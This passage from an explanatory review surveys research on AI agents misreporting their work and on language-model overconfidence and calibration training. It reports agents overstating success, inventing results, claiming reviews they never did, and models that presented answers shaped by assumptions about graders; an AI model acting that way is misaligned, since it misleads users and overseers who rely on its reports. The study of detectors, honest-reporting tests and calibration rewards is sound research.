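| Overstated success | 69.3% | An agent reported that all changes were in place after updating one form, but the page's other forms still had the old controls |
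| Misreported observations | 13.3% | After adding four items to a list of six, an agent reported a total of 14 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | An agent blamed one audio component for silence that several others could have caused |
| Evidence credited to the wrong thing | 8.3% | An agent reported that a new fix was running and healthy, but the health check was for the previous version |

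Only 13 of the 339 claims misstated whether or when the agent had done something, or what a particular action had changed. This category is the closest to claiming to have read an unopened file. Most of the other claims resemble the pull request and plugin cases, where the agent had done real work but concluded too much from it.

Invented actions may still be common. A developer soon notices a feature that doesn't work, but has little reason to suspect that an agent skipped 60 files. A sample of claims that users challenged will therefore include many false claims that a feature works and few invented actions, while OverclaimBench measures only invented actions.

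Sorting out a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user (median 3) and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent activity. Neither figure includes the time the user spent reading, testing or working out what had gone wrong.

### Is misreporting becoming more common?

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 coding sessions, including those in SWE-chat. They used GPT-5.4 to identify 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. In 22.58% of these episodes, the agent had misreported the state of its own work. Only violations of explicit instructions and misunderstandings of the request were more common. The percentage is a share of these episodes, not of all sessions.

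Misreporting's share of the episodes rose between February 2025 and April 2026, while the share involving faulty code fell. The rise is weak evidence that agents' reports became less truthful. Objections per message declined over the same period, so false reports could have become rarer even as their share grew. Developers also moved towards command-line agents, where misreporting makes up a larger share of the episodes (27%, against 20% for agents in a code editor). Within each type of agent, the increase was not statistically significant.

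Agents seldom corrected themselves. Tang and colleagues found about 1,500 episodes in which they could see a problem of any kind being resolved. In 91% of those, the agent fixed the problem only after the developer objected, and in 3% it fixed it unprompted.

### Claims of success after a failure

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) used records from tau2-bench, a test in which agents handle simulated customer service requests and software checks whether the final state of the system is right. Advani calls it "false success" when, for example, an agent tells a customer that it has processed a $686 refund but the database holds no such refund.

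Agents failed 1,730 of the 9,876 requests and falsely reported success in 616 of those failures (36%), or about 6% of all requests. The share of failures falsely reported as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Instead of checking whether an action had worked, Qwen3-Max-Thinking often argued in its written reasoning that it must have.

False success also varied by setting, making up 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecoms, where the simulated customer could also check the state of the system. An agent may be less likely to claim a success that the customer can immediately disprove. But telecoms was the only setting where the customer could check, and it had just 15 cases, so something else about those tasks could explain the difference.

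Advani found a higher rate, 75.8% of failures, on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps. The agents used GPT-4-era models, and the figure excludes agents that stopped without reporting a result.

A false success can be any of the three kinds of false report. On tau2-bench, Advani labeled a failed attempt a false success if its final message contained a confident phrase such as "has been processed". A person who checked 200 of the labels agreed with 91.5% of them. But an agent that issued a refund for the wrong amount could receive the same label as one that reported a refund it never issued.

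### Can software catch false reports?

Advani asked five language models to read each record and judge whether the agent had succeeded. None of them, with any of several prompts, could separate false successes from real ones with an AUROC above 0.65. The models tended to accept confident closing messages as evidence that the work was done. Giving them the full specification of the task didn't help.

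A simple classifier that counted words and word pairs reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. If a company reviewed only the most suspicious 10% of conversations, the classifier would catch 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. Half of the classifier's warnings would be false alarms. It had partly learned the vocabulary of one kind of business, and its AUROC fell to about 0.67 when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the other way round.

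Yang and colleagues had more success with FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to check a report one claim at a time. It picks out each claim that the record could confirm or refute, looks for relevant evidence, and gives a verdict with reasons. Its instructions draw on the four categories of false claims in the table above. For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same records and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

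| | FaithDetector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims it flagged (recall) | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Flagged claims that were unfaithful (precision) | 90.9% | 78.8% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.1% | 80.4% |

The F1 score combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

FaithDetector's F1 score is 88.9% on unfaithful claims and 97.2% on faithful ones, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. The score on unfaithful claims matters more here because faithful claims are more common and easier to recognise.

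In one case, an agent reported that it had built a list with "infinite scroll", but the code loaded more items only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector flagged this, but the simple request didn't. FaithDetector also unnecessarily flagged an agent for assuming that a routine installation command had created its usual file.

These results are more encouraging than Advani's, probably because the model is much newer and because FaithDetector has to find evidence for each claim. The researchers acknowledge that their labels may share some of FaithDetector's errors. A tool that examines only what a report claims would tend to miss what the report leaves out, and omissions were the usual problem with Grok-4.6 on OverclaimBench.

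### Why developers' own tests look better

Developers now measure false reports by their own models. Anthropic runs about 2,900 simulated sessions per model and has a judge score many kinds of behaviour, including "false completion claims". Claude Mythos 5 did about as well as recent Claude models, or better, on the honesty measures. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours OpenAI found in coding work.

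Anthropic also tests whether models summarize unsuccessful work honestly. It shows a model the record of a coding session that contains clear signs of failure, such as failed tests or missing features, and asks for a summary. All the records come from training runs in which the model that did the work had misled the user. A summary counts as dishonest if it doesn't include the failures unprompted.

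The technology blog Digital Applied (2026) reports dishonesty rates of 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 4.6% for Claude Fable 5. These figures fit Anthropic's own description, in which earlier models are above 50% and Mythos 5 is slightly worse than Opus 4.8 but far better than the rest.

On OverclaimBench, Fable 5 falsely claimed a full review in 74% of its incomplete runs. Both results can be right, because the two tests differ in several ways:

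- A failed test appears in the record as an error message. Nothing in the record announces that the agent never opened a file, so the agent has to compare the list of files with what it actually read.
- The summary test uses short records of work by another model. Anthropic calls this group of tests "toy" evaluations, and warns that they are less predictive of long sessions, where it expects these failures most.
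- The summary test asks only about the state of the work. On OverclaimBench, the agent has to describe its coverage while also producing the brief that the user asked for.

The 74% also leaves out runs in which Fable 5 opened every file. Counting all runs, Fable 5 falsely claimed a full review in 39%.

Newer Claude models therefore seem much better at reporting failures that they can see, but this improvement may not extend to work that they never did. In a review of 886 everyday uses of a nearly final Mythos 5, Anthropic found 16 cases (less than 2%) in which the model had reported work as done or verified when it wasn't. Claude searched for these cases, so the count may miss false reports that nobody had challenged.

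### Does training reward the appearance of success?

A common explanation for false reports is that post-training rewards work that looks finished. A grader that reads only the final message may give a lower score to an agent that admits to skipping 60 files than to one that claims a full review. Training would then favour the false claim, even though nobody intended it.

Smyth and colleagues also raise the possibility that, if the training tasks were short, agents always did the work they reported during training. Training would then never have separated doing the work from claiming to have done it, and the difference would appear only on longer, more tedious tasks.

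Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI traced false claims by its o3 model about its own actions to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. When Anthropic reviewed training records for Mythos 5, it found cases in which the model, because of its assumptions about the grader, presented an answer that its own reasoning had shown to be wrong. The model's unspoken reasoning about graders also affected how strongly it emphasised that it was following instructions.

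If a developer trained an agent using a judge that trusts confident closing messages, as Advani's judges did, the judge would reward false claims of success. Yang and colleagues cite a similar problem in Qwen-AgentWorld, where a model learning to simulate the results of an agent's actions began adding assurances of success to its output. This raised its scores from a judge without making the simulation more accurate.

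None of this shows how much of the misreporting comes from training rewards. To measure that, researchers would have to train the same model twice, once with graders that check the agent's record and once with graders that don't, and compare the reports. Models might also have learned to misreport from human writing, since people sometimes say they have reviewed documents they only skimmed.

OpenAI tried to correct o3's behaviour by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models came later, yet 94% of their incomplete reviews on OverclaimBench were misleading. This doesn't prove the correction failed, because there is no result for a GPT-5.6 model trained without it. But an agent that has learned to admit a task is impossible may still not say that it stopped early on a task it could have finished.

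Smyth and colleagues therefore recommend checking reports against the full record of the work when judging whether a change in training has helped. Yang and colleagues propose scoring the work and the report separately, and warn that penalising only false claims would teach agents to say as little as possible. Their proposed test compares overstated, accurate and overly cautious reports of the same work, and gives full marks only to the accurate one. They also warn that an agent trained against an imperfect detector may learn to evade it.

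## Why are models overconfident, and can training correct it?

Models are overconfident partly because most tests and training rewards give credit for right answers and count "I don't know" as a failure. Adding a reward for accurate confidence removes much of this overconfidence. In some experiments it also helps a model tell its right answers from its wrong ones, though it usually leaves much room for improvement.

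Kalai, Nachum and colleagues give the best-known explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), where "hallucination" means a plausible falsehood. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They argue that pre-training makes some hallucinations unavoidable, and that the usual way of testing models then discourages developers from removing them.

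### Errors that come from rare facts

Spelling and grammar follow patterns that a model can learn from many examples. Birthdays follow no such patterns, so a model can learn a person's birthday only if it appeared in the training text.

Kalai and colleagues turn this into a proof by comparing two tasks, writing statements and sorting them into valid and invalid. Any model that assigns probabilities to statements can also sort them, by accepting those above a certain probability. If $e_{\text{sort}}$ is its error rate on an even mix of valid statements and random errors, its error rate when writing, $e_{\text{write}}$, satisfies

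$$e_{\text{write}} \geq 2e_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of possible valid and invalid statements, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration, which pre-training should keep small. For birthdays that never appeared in the training text, the model can sort true dates from false ones no better than chance, so $e_{\text{sort}}$ is about one half. There are 364 wrong dates for every right one, so the second term is tiny. The model will therefore be wrong almost every time it gives a date for one of these birthdays.

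A statistical method due to Alan Turing can estimate how many facts are missing from the training text. If 20 of the 100 butterflies in a net belong to species that appear only once, the next butterfly caught has roughly a 20% chance of being a new species. Similarly, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

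A program that looked up answers in a fixed list, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would avoid these errors. A base model can't do this, because its loss would increase if it said "I don't know" more often than its training text predicts. Rare facts don't explain every error. Models often invent references to books and articles, even though real ones tend to be mentioned many times. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this happens because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

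This part of the argument explains errors better than it explains overconfidence. A base model that gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365 is well calibrated, although the date it produces will almost certainly be wrong. The reason an assistant presents that date as a fact has to be found in what happens after pre-training.

### Tests that reward guessing

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a chance $p$ of being right, guessing earns $p$ points on average and declining earns none, so the model scores best by always guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for declining. The tenth, WildBench, could give "I don't know" a lower score than a fair answer containing factual errors.

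Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so a method that makes a model more cautious can appear to make it worse. For example, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the same researchers tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They ran each model with the questions alone, and again with a note saying that only right answers earned credit, so the model should make its best guess.

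| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

In the first comparison, o4-mini answered more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini but also gave almost four times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-mini answered more correctly when both models were told that wrong answers carried no penalty.

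The table also shows that GPT-5-mini mostly declined questions it would have gotten wrong. It was right on 43% of the questions it chose to answer. When told to guess, it answered about 62 more questions in every 100 and got about six more right, a success rate of only 9%. GPT-5-mini easily passes this check, which AA-Omniscience lacks.

### Putting the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence level $t$ and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. This is the earlier rule for when to answer, worked backwards from the confidence level to the penalty. The expected score from answering is then

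$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. At $t = 0.75$, the penalty is $0.75/0.25 = 3$ points, so a model with an 80% chance of being right gains an average of $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$ points by answering, and one with a 70% chance loses an average of 0.2.

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and AA-Omniscience already uses one. Kalai and colleagues also propose stating the scoring rule in each question, in the tests that developers already care about. This removes the need to guess how cautious to be, so the tests can measure a model's judgement more directly.

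They tried this on SimpleQA with four models. The table gives the average score per question when a wrong answer lost one point. It compares the unmodified models with versions that used a simple safeguard, answering twice and declining if the two answers disagreed.

| | Rule not stated | Rule stated | Rule stated, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
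| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the rule helped all four models. They declined more often as the penalty rose, whereas the models that Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested hardly reacted to penalties. But telling a model the penalty doesn't improve its estimate of its chances of being right, and when the penalty for a wrong answer was three or nine points, all four unmodified models scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question.

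The safeguard shows why the scoring rule matters to developers. It lowered every model's ordinary accuracy, taking GPT-5 from 49% to 42%, for example, but improved every model's score under the stated penalty.

### Would people use a chatbot that often declines?

The main objection is commercial. In Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield accepts the mathematics but argues that the remedy would ruin the experience of using a chatbot. People are used to getting an answer to almost anything, and Xing expects that many would leave if chatbots answered "I don't know" even 30% of the time. Estimating confidence also takes extra computation.

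One reply is that the method doesn't require a cautious chatbot, because the level $t$ can be low when mistakes do little harm, as in a pub quiz, and high when someone asks about a lift's load limit. Google has also released Gemini 4 Argon, which declines or only partly answers about half the questions in AA-Omniscience, so commercial pressure hasn't ruled out cautious models. But those questions are much more obscure than what most people ask, so the release is weak evidence of how users would react to frequent refusals in ordinary conversation.

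Kalai and colleagues concede a related problem: users rarely say how sure they want a model to be. A model could learn to follow every stated rule perfectly and still have to guess how cautious to be in an ordinary chat.

It is also unclear how much of the overconfidence comes from the tests. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the incentive to guess as causes, but don't separate the two in an experiment. The incentive to guess would also explain only why models answer, not why they sound certain, since a model could give its best guess and add that it is 20% sure without losing points on any of these tests.

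### How post-training can raise confidence

Human preferences may explain why models rarely add such a warning. During post-training, people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a reward model to predict which one people will prefer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that reward models learn this preference. If raters can't tell whether an answer is right, a confident tone raises the scores of right and wrong answers equally. Training on those scores would then raise the model's confidence in both, making it overconfident without helping it tell them apart.

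Rewards based on automatic checks avoid the raters' tastes but have a different problem. Suppose that, on a certain kind of question, a model's first choice is right 60% of the time and its second choice 40%. If it gives its first choice with probability $q$, its average reward is

$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$$

The expected reward is highest at $q = 1$, so training pushes the token probability of the first choice towards 100%, even though the answer is right only 60% of the time. This may partly explain why GPT-4's token probabilities became less calibrated after post-training. Any confidence the model states doesn't affect this reward, so nothing in training corrects it.

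### A reward for accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence $q$ after each answer, and subtracted the Brier penalty from the usual reward. If $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = y - (q-y)^2$$

A right answer earns 1 point at 100% confidence and 0.84 at 60%. A wrong answer loses 1 point at 100% and 0.36 at 60%.

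Now suppose the answer's true chance of being right is $p$. The expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2$$

$$\phantom{\mathbb{E}[R]} = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The second line is highest when $q = p$, so the model does best by stating the true probability. Its value is then $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

The second property isn't automatic, because a model rewarded only for calibration could get a perfect score by giving deliberately wrong answers with 0% confidence. Adding a reward for correctness doesn't always fix this if log loss replaces the Brier penalty. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would earn 0.5 on average for correctness and lose 0.69 to the penalty, for a total of −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would score zero. With the Brier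 penalty, the first answer would average 0.25 and the second would still score zero.

### What the calibration reward achieved

Damani and colleagues used their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), to train the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question requires combining facts from two paragraphs, and they removed one or both of these from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often lack the evidence it needed. For comparison, they trained another copy of the base model with a reward for correctness alone, and trained a second model to judge that copy's answers.

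| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | ECE, six other sets | AUROC, six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, separate judge | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model trained for correctness had an ECE of 0.37, equal to its error rate, and an AUROC of 0.50, the same results it would get by always stating 100% confidence. RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error while lowering accuracy by less than one percentage point. It also improved discrimination, although some of that gain may come from the model noticing that a paragraph was missing, which is easier than noticing a gap in its own knowledge.

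The reward improved calibration more than the prompt did. Asking the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. Without this analysis, the RLCR model still had an ECE of 0.09, and its responses were less than half as long.

Results on maths were more mixed. RLCR had an ECE of 0.10, compared with 0.26 for the correctness reward, at almost the same accuracy. But its AUROC was 0.67, well below the separate judge's 0.78. RLCR matched the judge after the model was briefly trained to imitate 500 analyses of uncertainty written by DeepSeek-R1, but that version was less accurate on other subjects, at 43.8% compared with 50.9% for ordinary RLCR.

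### Numbers the model never tries

A model can learn only from the confidence levels it states. If it states "95%" almost every time, it rarely gets to learn that "30%" would have earned a higher reward on a hard question. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that this limits RLCR and similar methods. Before training, three small models stated less than 50% confidence in under 5% of their responses. The researchers proved that the training signal for each confidence level is at most proportional to how often the model already states it.

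Training Qwen3-8B with RLCR, a reinforcement learning method that rewards calibrated confidence, lowered its expected calibration error but didn't raise its AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The model shifted between a few confidence scores that it used often, which improved its calibration only on average. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on one set of maths problems than on another, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

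Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of imitation training before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and each response gets a confidence target halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the response's score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model solves a problem in 60% of attempts, its right answers get a target of 80% and its wrong answers 30%. The researchers then select equal numbers of responses for every target, so the model is trained to state low confidence as often as high. It imitates the reasoning only from right answers, to avoid learning its own mistakes.

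| | Accuracy, maths | ECE, maths | AUROC, maths | ECE, other reasoning | AUROC, other reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Correctness reward | 64% | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| RLCR | 65% | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT alone | 59% | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67% | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

RLCR looks better in these final results than in the training curves. On the maths tests, its AUROC was 0.82, compared with 0.72 for the original model, so it had learned some discrimination even without CalibSFT. Adding CalibSFT improved on this, and it also improved four other methods that reward calibration. On other kinds of reasoning, CalibSFT alone reduced discrimination from 0.66 to 0.61 but roughly halved the ECE.

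### Teaching a small model from its own record

Imitation training can fail completely if the examples are badly chosen. In April 2026, Cacioli tried to improve the confidence ratings of Gemma 3 4B, which had stated near-maximum confidence on almost every trivia question. The model answered 2,000 training questions ten times each. Cacioli converted the number of right answers to each question into a confidence target, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten, and trained the model to give its most common answer followed by that target.

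Under Cacioli's preregistered plan, a question entered the training set only if the model's most common answer to it was right. This rule was meant to avoid teaching the model false answers, but it removed almost all the examples of low confidence, because the model usually got a question right every time or wrong every time. The model learned to keep outputting 95% confidence. Its AUROC fell from 0.55 to 0.51 and its accuracy from 57% to 50%, and under the registered plan the project should have stopped there.

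Cacioli then tried again without the rule, using all 2,000 questions. The AUROC on new trivia questions rose to 0.77. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled confidence targets stayed at 0.50, so the improvement came from the targets. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which the training didn't include, the AUROC rose only from 0.54 to 0.62.

The improvement was partial in other ways too. The model stated only two confidence levels, and was right 22% of the time when it said 5% and 77% of the time when it said 95%. Its accuracy again fell to about 50%. The false answers in its training set probably weren't the main cause, because the first attempt lost just as much accuracy without any. The result needs repeating, since Cacioli tested one small model once and devised the successful version after seeing the first one fail.

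### Rescaling after the fact

Rescaling leaves the model unchanged, like the relabelling of Model B in the worked example. One method, histogram binning, relabels each group of answers with the accuracy observed in that group. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) uses it as a baseline.

Before training, Gemma 3 4B gave nearly every answer the same confidence, so binning would turn almost all of its numbers into about 57% and leave it close to Model A. After the second training attempt, binning would turn 95% into 77% and 5% into 22%. Both versions would then have an ECE close to zero on those questions, but the trained version would have a Brier score of about 0.175, compared with 0.245 for the untrained one, because training improved its discrimination and binning would not.

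Rescaling may be enough when a model already has a signal that separates right answers from wrong ones. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, the correctness-trained model's token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.72 on HotpotQA, slightly above the 0.69 of RLCR's stated confidence. The probabilities were poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.36, but rescaling can correct this kind of error. Someone with access to the probabilities might therefore have matched RLCR on HotpotQA by rescaling them, without retraining the model. On the six other datasets, however, RLCR discriminated better, with an AUROC of 0.68 against 0.60.

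The correction also needs labelled examples from the same task. With 100 past answers in a group and a true accuracy of 80%, the observed accuracy will typically be off by about four percentage points, so that level of precision across ten groups would take around 1,000 answers. The past answers also have to resemble the new ones. For example, a correction learned from Gemini 3 Pro's results on the easier software repairs would still leave its estimates for the harder ones almost 60 points too high.

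Rescaling can be more useful with extra information, such as each question's subject. If a model states 90% confidence on every question but is right on 90% of history questions and 50% of maths questions, rescaling each subject separately will keep its confidence at 90% for history and lower it to 50% for maths. This creates some discrimination, but it comes from the labelled examples and the choice of groups, and the model's right and wrong maths answers still get the same confidence.

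## Do larger and newer models know their limits better?

Models learn their limits to some extent as they improve, and the more they do, the less special training in calibration they need. Larger models tend to be less overconfident, but mainly because they are right more often. The newest models know far more than those of a year ago, but when they don't know an answer, some still guess about as often as the older models did.

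"Scale" can mean the number of parameters, general capability, release date or the amount of reasoning before an answer. These usually increase together, so comparing an old model with a new one rarely shows which of them caused any difference.

### Rising accuracy can look like self-knowledge

Suppose every model in a family states 90% confidence on every question. A small model that is right half the time has an ECE of 0.40, while a large one that is right 85% of the time has an ECE of 0.05. Both have an AUROC of 0.5, because neither states more confidence in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

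*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) found much the same pattern in real models. The median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% for every combination of model and question set. Within each family, the larger models had lower calibration errors because their accuracy was closer to their stated confidence, which hardly changed with size.

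This calibration disappears when the questions get harder. Qwen2.5-7B's confidence needed almost no correction on ARC, a set of school science questions, where the best temperature was 0.97 (a temperature of 1 changes nothing). On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, it was 8.94.

*Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) separated size from accuracy by comparing three models only on questions where their results were the same. It used 780 difficult questions that all three got right and 656 that all three got wrong. The Brier score got worse with each increase in size. The test is small and leaves out every question on which the models differed, but it suggests that larger models aren't better calibrated once their extra accuracy is set aside.

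Results for discrimination are mixed. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) found that larger models were often, but not always, better at telling true statements from false ones. *Calibration Is Not Enough* found that the quality of confidence estimates improved slightly with size, though the improvement varied with the model and the method. Kadavath and colleagues saw a clear size trend in 2022 for token probabilities on multiple-choice questions, but it doesn't seem to extend to every kind of confidence.

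### Small and large models on command-line tasks

*Blind Spots* (October 2026) compared two small models with a larger one on tasks such as configuring a server or repairing a code repository. The small models were Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9 billion parameters, and Tmax-9B, a version of it with further training for this kind of work. The larger model, GLM-5.2, has 744 billion parameters and was among the strongest open-weight models on these tasks.

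Each model estimated its chance of success on a task from the task's description alone. The researchers averaged five estimates per task, then compared the average with the results of up to 32 separate attempts. They used 100 tasks from TBLite and 89 harder ones from Terminal-Bench 2.1. The predictions in the table are the actual success rates plus the reported overconfidence.

| | GLM-5.2 | Tmax-9B | Qwen3.5-9B |
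|---|---|---|---|
| TBLite: predicted | 86% | 77% | 80% |
| TBLite: actual | 73% | 55% | 42% |
| TBLite: overconfidence | 13 points | 22 points | 38 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1: predicted | 77% | 56% | 63% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1: actual | 62% | 32% | 22% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1: overconfidence | 15 points | 24 points | 41 points |

On TBLite, the three predictions were within 9 points of each other, while the success rates differed by up to 31 points. GLM-5.2 was less overconfident mostly because it was better at the tasks. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

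All three models lowered their predictions on the harder tasks by nearly as much as their success rates fell. They could therefore distinguish the harder set from the easier one, which the repair agents tested by Fradkin and Krishnan and by Kaddour and colleagues mostly failed to do.

The study doesn't give AUROCs, but its Brier scores on TBLite allow a rough check of discrimination. If a model is overconfident by $b$ on average, subtracting $b$ from all its estimates lowers its Brier score by $b^2$. We can then compare the result with the score the model would get by always stating its average success rate, as Model A does in the worked example.

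| | GLM-5.2 | Tmax-9B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| After removing average overconfidence | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Always stating the average success rate | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

After this correction, all three models score about the same as a forecast that doesn't distinguish between tasks. The models may still have some ability to tell tasks apart, because estimates that are too extreme can hide it. But nearly all of GLM-5.2's advantage over the small models comes from its lower overconfidence and its higher success rate.

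GLM-5.2 was clearly better at judging finished work. The researchers gave each model the records of 32 attempts at the same task and had it score them, then checked whether the attempt with the highest score had succeeded. Because the attempts are all at the same task, recognising easy tasks doesn't help, so this tests the judgement that Hathidara separated from that ability. With attempts by Qwen3.5-9B on TBLite, choosing at random would succeed 42% of the time and choosing perfectly 85%. Qwen3.5-9B's choices succeeded 54% of the time, Tmax-9B's 55% and GLM-5.2's 65%.

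The difference was larger when the models judged their own attempts. On TBLite, GLM-5.2 closed 74% of the gap between random and perfect choices, compared with 28% for Qwen3.5-9B and 23% for Tmax-9B. On the harder tasks, GLM-5.2 closed 52% of the gap, compared with 41% for Qwen3.5-9B and 44% for Tmax-9B.

These results can't show that size is the cause, because GLM-5.2 also comes from a different developer and had different training. Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B are the same size, yet their overconfidence differed by 16 points on TBLite, more than the 9 points between Tmax-9B and GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 was also the only large model in the study, so the results may not hold for the strongest commercial models. Barkan and colleagues' results also suggest caution, since more capable models were less overconfident on their Python tasks only within the Claude family.

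### A year of AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience can separate gains in knowledge from gains in judging when to decline a question. When Jackson and colleagues launched it in November 2025, the best net score was 4.8, and only three of the 36 models scored above zero. By December 2026, the best score was 67, according to Artificial Analysis. The benchmark's October revision lowered most models' scores, so it didn't cause this rise.

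The table shows the leading model at four points in time. For March and August, it uses later rankings from Jackson and colleagues. Figures marked "~" are derived from rounded figures.

| | Right | Wrong | Partial or not attempted | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025: Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | ~31% | ~33% | ~49% | 4.8 |
| March 2026: Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | ~22% | ~22% | 50% | 33 |
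| August 2026: Claude Fable 5 | 65% | ~22% | ~13% | ~63% | 43 |
| December 2026 (revised test): Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | ~12% | ~9% | ~57% | 67 |

The leaders' accuracy more than doubled, but their hallucination rate didn't fall. If $a$ is the accuracy and $h$ the hallucination rate, then

$$\text{net score} = 100 \times \bigl(a - h(1-a)\bigr)$$

A model with Claude Opus 4.1's rate of 49% and Claude Fable 5.2's accuracy of 79% would have a net score of about 69, slightly above the actual 67. The extra knowledge is therefore enough to explain the whole rise. The comparison is imperfect because the questions Fable 5.2 gets wrong are probably harder than those Opus 4.1 got wrong.

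General capability is a poor guide to caution too. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 led Artificial Analysis' overall index of capability and was the most accurate model on AA-Omniscience, but *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, notes that it ranked 15th at avoiding wrong answers. Its successor, Claude Fable 5.1, got 67% of the questions right in the September ranking by Jackson and colleagues, two points more than Fable 5, but its net score was still 43 because it also gave more wrong answers. (These scores describe a combined system, because Anthropic's safeguards pass some of Fable's questions to an older model. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* puts the share at roughly 8% across the overall index.)

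### Larger models know more but may guess more

At launch, Jackson and colleagues plotted the results of open-weight models against their number of parameters. Accuracy rose clearly with size, but larger models didn't consistently have lower hallucination rates. Their March 2026 ranking includes the Qwen3.5 family, which allows a comparison between models of the same generation from one developer.

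| Parameters | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 1% | 36% | 37% | −35 |
| 4 billion | 13% | 70% | 80% | −57 |
| 9 billion | 15% | 70% | 82% | −56 |
| 27 billion | 21% | 63% | 80% | −42 |
| 122 billion | 25% | 64% | 85% | −40 |
| 397 billion | 31% | 61% | 89% | −30 |

Among models with at least 4 billion parameters, accuracy more than doubled as size increased, but the hallucination rate also rose. The smallest model answered almost nothing correctly, but it declined to answer so often that it had a higher net score than every other model in the table except the largest.

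### Some newer models decline much more wisely

A few developers changed how often their models decline to answer without much changing how many questions the models got right. The same March ranking includes two clear cases. The last column shows how many questions the newer model would have got right if it had the older one's knowledge and had declined questions at random.

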